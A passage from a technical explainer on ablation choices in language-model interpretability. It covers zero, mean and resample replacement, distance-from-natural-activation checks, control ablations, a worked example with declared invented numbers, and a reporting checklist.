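Their remedy applies to learned-subspace swaps. While the directions are being learned, it penalises the distance between each altered activation and the average of natural activations with the intended properties. On an artificial ten-class task, this reduced the distance to natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the swaps still produced the intended answer more than 99% of the time. The directions also transferred better to classes they had not been trained on. But the penalty reduces harmless and pernicious shifts alike, and a smaller shift can still activate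 an unused pathway. Zero, mean and resample ablation have no learned directions, so the remedy doesn't apply to them.

### Does the question determine the replacement?

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. If everything outside the indirect-object circuit outputs zero, the circuit must make the network produce a name and also determine which one is correct. If everything outside it instead outputs its mean over similar prompts, the circuit only has to determine the correct name.

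In an online discussion of these results, one commenter argued that there is always a correct ablation if the question is clear enough. The commenter considered zero ablation right for studying what would rebuild a behaviour from nothing, and a task mean or resampling right for studying what separates inputs within a task. Miller and colleagues agreed that the question matters, but for some experiments they saw no clearly correct choice between mean and resample ablation. Another commenter saw mean ablation as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. Miller and colleagues replied that resampling, unlike mean ablation, pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer.

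The claim about zero ablation is doubtful. In the earlier example of a unit that computes ReLU(c + s − 5), s might carry the name while c only supplies a value near 5. Zeroing c would then make the unit output zero, so any set of components that reproduces the behaviour under zero ablation has to include c. That is correct if the question is which existing components must keep running when all others output zero. But someone rebuilding the behaviour could leave out c and change the −5 to 0. Zero ablation therefore requires that nothing replace a missing constant, a condition few researchers intend.

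A mean over ordinary text often suits the rebuilding question better because it keeps the general offset but removes most of the signal that a name comes next. A commenter made a similar point, and Miller and colleagues agreed that such a mean should work as well as zero.

Zero ablation is the right choice when the question is what happens if a component is deleted outright. *Thinking Sparks!* calls its zero ablation an "intentionally aggressive removal test" that shows what happens when a group of heads is completely turned off. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal, not as a faithful estimate of what they normally do.

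| Question | Suitable replacement | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if someone deletes this component and changes nothing else? | Zero | The result doesn't show what the component computes |
| What makes the network produce a name at all? | Mean or resampled outputs from ordinary text | The replacement may signal a different kind of text |
| What makes it choose one name over another? | Mean or resampled outputs from the same task | The mean may never occur, and a resampled output may favour a wrong name |
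| How well could it do without the component's information? | Optimal constant | The constant may activate a backup |

A well-matched replacement can still distort the score, so a researcher also needs to check the result itself.

### Compare the mean with the spread

The cheapest check requires no ablation at all. A researcher runs the intact network on the reference distribution, records the component's output, and calculates how much of its average squared length comes from the mean:

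share = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + V)

Here μ is the mean output and V is the variance around it. If the share is close to 0, zero and mean ablation insert almost the same value and should give similar scores. If it is close to 1, zero ablation mainly removes a constant.

Zero and mean ablation can have different effects when a model's activations average far from zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) identified residual stream entries that respond to particular grammatical rules in seven language models, then ablated the top 1% for each rule. The effects of zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in models whose activations average close to zero, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero.

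A large mean suggests that the zero-ablation score may be wrong, but doesn't prove it. Later layers may not rely on the offset, as in Gemma-3-12B, where zeroing very large activations did little harm. Zero can also be a poor replacement when the mean is small, since it may lie between the values the component normally takes. The first token needs its own mean, as in mean ablation.

### Measure the distance from natural activations

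The next check is to compare the length of the residual stream with and without the ablation, just before each later normalisation layer. This shows how much the ablation changes that layer's scaling of the other contributions. The check can still miss an unusual activation, because an activation can have a normal length but point in an unusual direction.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which score a language model's answers), therefore measures a distance. It records each component's natural outputs and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the entries vary together. The distance of a replacement a is then:

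D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

The Mahalanobis distance, D, gives more weight to deviations in directions in which the component rarely varies. The library flags a replacement if D is greater than 2.

A fixed threshold like this can be misleading unless it is compared with the distances of the head's natural outputs. If a head's 64 output numbers follow a normal distribution, about 95% of its natural outputs have a distance between 6.6 and 9.4, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them. The mean always has a distance of 0, so it would pass even if the head never outputs anything like it.

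Measuring the distance from the replacement value to the nearest natural activation avoids this problem. The baseline is the same distance measured for natural activations left out of the reference set. If these are typically 1.5 from their nearest neighbour and zero is 6 away, zero is unusual for that component. A mean that lies in a gap between natural activations should also have a distance above the baseline.

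Distance alone doesn't show whether a shift caused damage. The library labels a flagged shift harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in score, and pernicious otherwise. But removing essential information also has a large effect, so the library can label a shift pernicious even when the unusual replacement did no extra harm.

Grant and colleagues describe a better way to tell harmless shifts in activations from harmful ones. The researcher finds the natural activations nearest to the altered one, fits the main directions in which they vary, and isolates the part of the shift that these directions can't account for. The researcher then adds only that part to other natural activations. If the output hardly changes, the unnatural part was probably harmless, at least in the contexts tested.

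### Ablate components that should not matter

A third check is to ablate other components, ideally ones with no known role in the task. If this also hurts performance considerably, part of the original score probably comes from general disruption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends such controls because an intervention can create off-distribution states or affect several correlated variables at once.

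In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on school maths problems by 40.6%. Zeroing five random heads reduced it by about 6%, with a standard deviation almost as large. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a smaller contrast on grammar tests, where zeroing the selected entries lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average and zeroing random entries lowered it by 1.68%. General disruption could therefore account for roughly a fifth of the effect they found.

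Random controls can still be unfair. If the selected heads have much larger mean outputs than the random ones, zeroing them removes larger offsets. A better control uses heads at similar depths whose mean outputs are similar in size. Even then, a control head that seems irrelevant may have a role that nobody has found.

Other tasks can also serve as a control. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for each of several kinds of task in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Counterfactually ablating the language neurons lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on language tasks and by 0.4 points on other tasks. To test whether chance could produce such a contrast, the study randomly reassigned tasks to categories 10,000 times. Such a comparison can show that damage is specific to language tasks, but removing an offset that only those tasks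 need would also cause specific damage.

Controls are just as important when a study keeps a few heads and ablates the rest. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of languages with little training data, ran this test on a comparison set of "near-zero" heads. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping these heads and zeroing all the others retained 69.9% of the full model's accuracy. Yet zeroing only the near-zero heads reduced accuracy by just 5.6%. The study suggests that high accuracy with only a few heads kept can reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads. Such a result is therefore weak evidence that the full model relies on the heads that were kept.

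### Repeat the ablation with another method

Many studies repeat their main experiment with a different replacement for the ablated activations. Mean ablation of the five maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance by 36.3%, while zero ablation reduced it by 40.6%. The results varied by about 6 points between samples of problems, so there is no clear difference between the methods.

Agreement between zero and mean ablation is less informative if the component's mean is close to zero, because both methods then insert nearly the same value. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.999 between the two, which shows that the choice hardly matters in those models but is not independent evidence that either method is right. Resample ablation would be a stronger second test for those models.

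Comparing how ablation methods rank components is also important, as well as comparing effect sizes. *Beyond Importance* (2026) measured how sensitive GPT-2 small's recall of facts is to 24 groups of components. The first layer's MLP block ranked highest whether activations were replaced with zeros, means or outputs from other inputs, although the sizes of some effects depended on the method. This supports the claim that recall is most sensitive to that block, but gives less support for the order of the other 23 groups, since methods can agree on the top-ranked group and disagree about the rest.

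Disagreement can help to explain a score:

| Pattern | A likely explanation |
|---|---|
| High with zero, low with mean and resample | Later layers rely on the component's offset |
| High with zero and mean, low with resample | The network needs a value of ordinary size but not the information in it |
| High with resample, low with mean | Resampled values signal false answers |
| High with all three | The network probably uses the information, though all three methods may add some spoofing |

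These explanations are hypotheses. A low mean-ablation score beside a high resample score could also mean that the constant activated a backup, for example.

### Vary the reference distribution and the number of draws

The last check is to repeat the ablation with a mean or resampled activations from a different set of inputs. If a head's score is low when its output is replaced with the mean over task prompts, but high when it is replaced with the mean over ordinary text, the output probably includes a signal that all the task prompts share. This check doesn't determine which score is correct.

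For resample ablation, a researcher can split the draws into two halves and rank the components separately with each. If the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.7, then a correlation of 0.7 with another method isn't evidence that the methods disagree, because two sets of draws from the same method match no better. Using four times as many draws halves the random error in each score.

### One head through the checks

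All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher zeroes an attention head on prompts like the one about Mary and John and measures a KL divergence of 0.30, which ranks the head fourth in importance out of 144.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Length of the mean output, and spread around it | 6 and 2 |
| Length of the residual stream, intact and with the head at zero | 20 and 19 |
| Distance to the nearest natural output: unused natural outputs, mean, zero | 1.5, 1.4, 5.5 |
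| Damage from zeroing random heads | 0.02 |
| Damage from zeroing heads with equally large means | 0.19 |
| Damage from mean ablation, and rank | 0.08, 21st |
| Damage from resample ablation, and rank | 0.13, 19th |
| Damage using the mean over ordinary text | 0.10 |
| Resample ablation with a new set of draws | 0.12 |

The mean accounts for 36/(36 + 4), or 90%, of the average squared length of the head's output, so zero ablation mostly removes a constant. The residual stream becomes only 5% shorter, so rescaling is unlikely to cause most of the damage. But the distance from zero to the nearest natural output is almost four times the distance from a typical natural output to its nearest neighbor.

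This head seems exceptional compared with random heads, but much less so compared with heads that have equally large means, because zeroing those does almost two thirds as much damage. Switching to mean ablation reduces the head's score from 0.30 to 0.08 and moves it from 4th to 21st place. Resample ablation gives a similar rank, and the score hardly changes with new draws.

Ablating with the mean over ordinary text distinguishes a general offset from a function specific to the task. Here it gives 0.10, so most of the constant that later layers need is also present in ordinary text. If it had given 0.27, the head might be sending a signal common to all these prompts, such as that a name comes next, and the high zero-ablation score would have reflected a real function specific to the task.

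The researcher can say that the head probably carries some information that helps the network distinguish these prompts, but the results don't support calling it one of the four most important heads. Even 0.08 may be too high, since the constant used in optimal ablation might do less damage.

### What to report

Other researchers can judge an ablation result only if they know what replaced the original output and how the study measured the effect. A report should state:

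- **The question.** Does "important" mean that the network uses the component, or that it can't do without it?
- **The intervention.** Which components and token positions did the study ablate, did it include the first position, and did it replace whole outputs or single connections?
- **The replacement.** For means and resampled values, this includes the reference distribution, the number of inputs or draws, whether the test inputs were among them, and whether each position had its own mean.
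- **The measure.** Does it compare the ablated network with the intact one or with correct answers? If the score is a percentage, what are its end points, and did the study average before or after dividing?
- **The raw results.** The scores of the intact network, the ablated network and the controls should appear separately, with their variation between prompts.
- **The size of the shift.** This means the component's mean and spread, and the distance from natural activations beside a natural baseline.
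- **The training.** If the developers used dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout, which units did it remove, and how often?
- **The second method.** The report should give the full ranking under each replacement, including the components on which the methods disagree.
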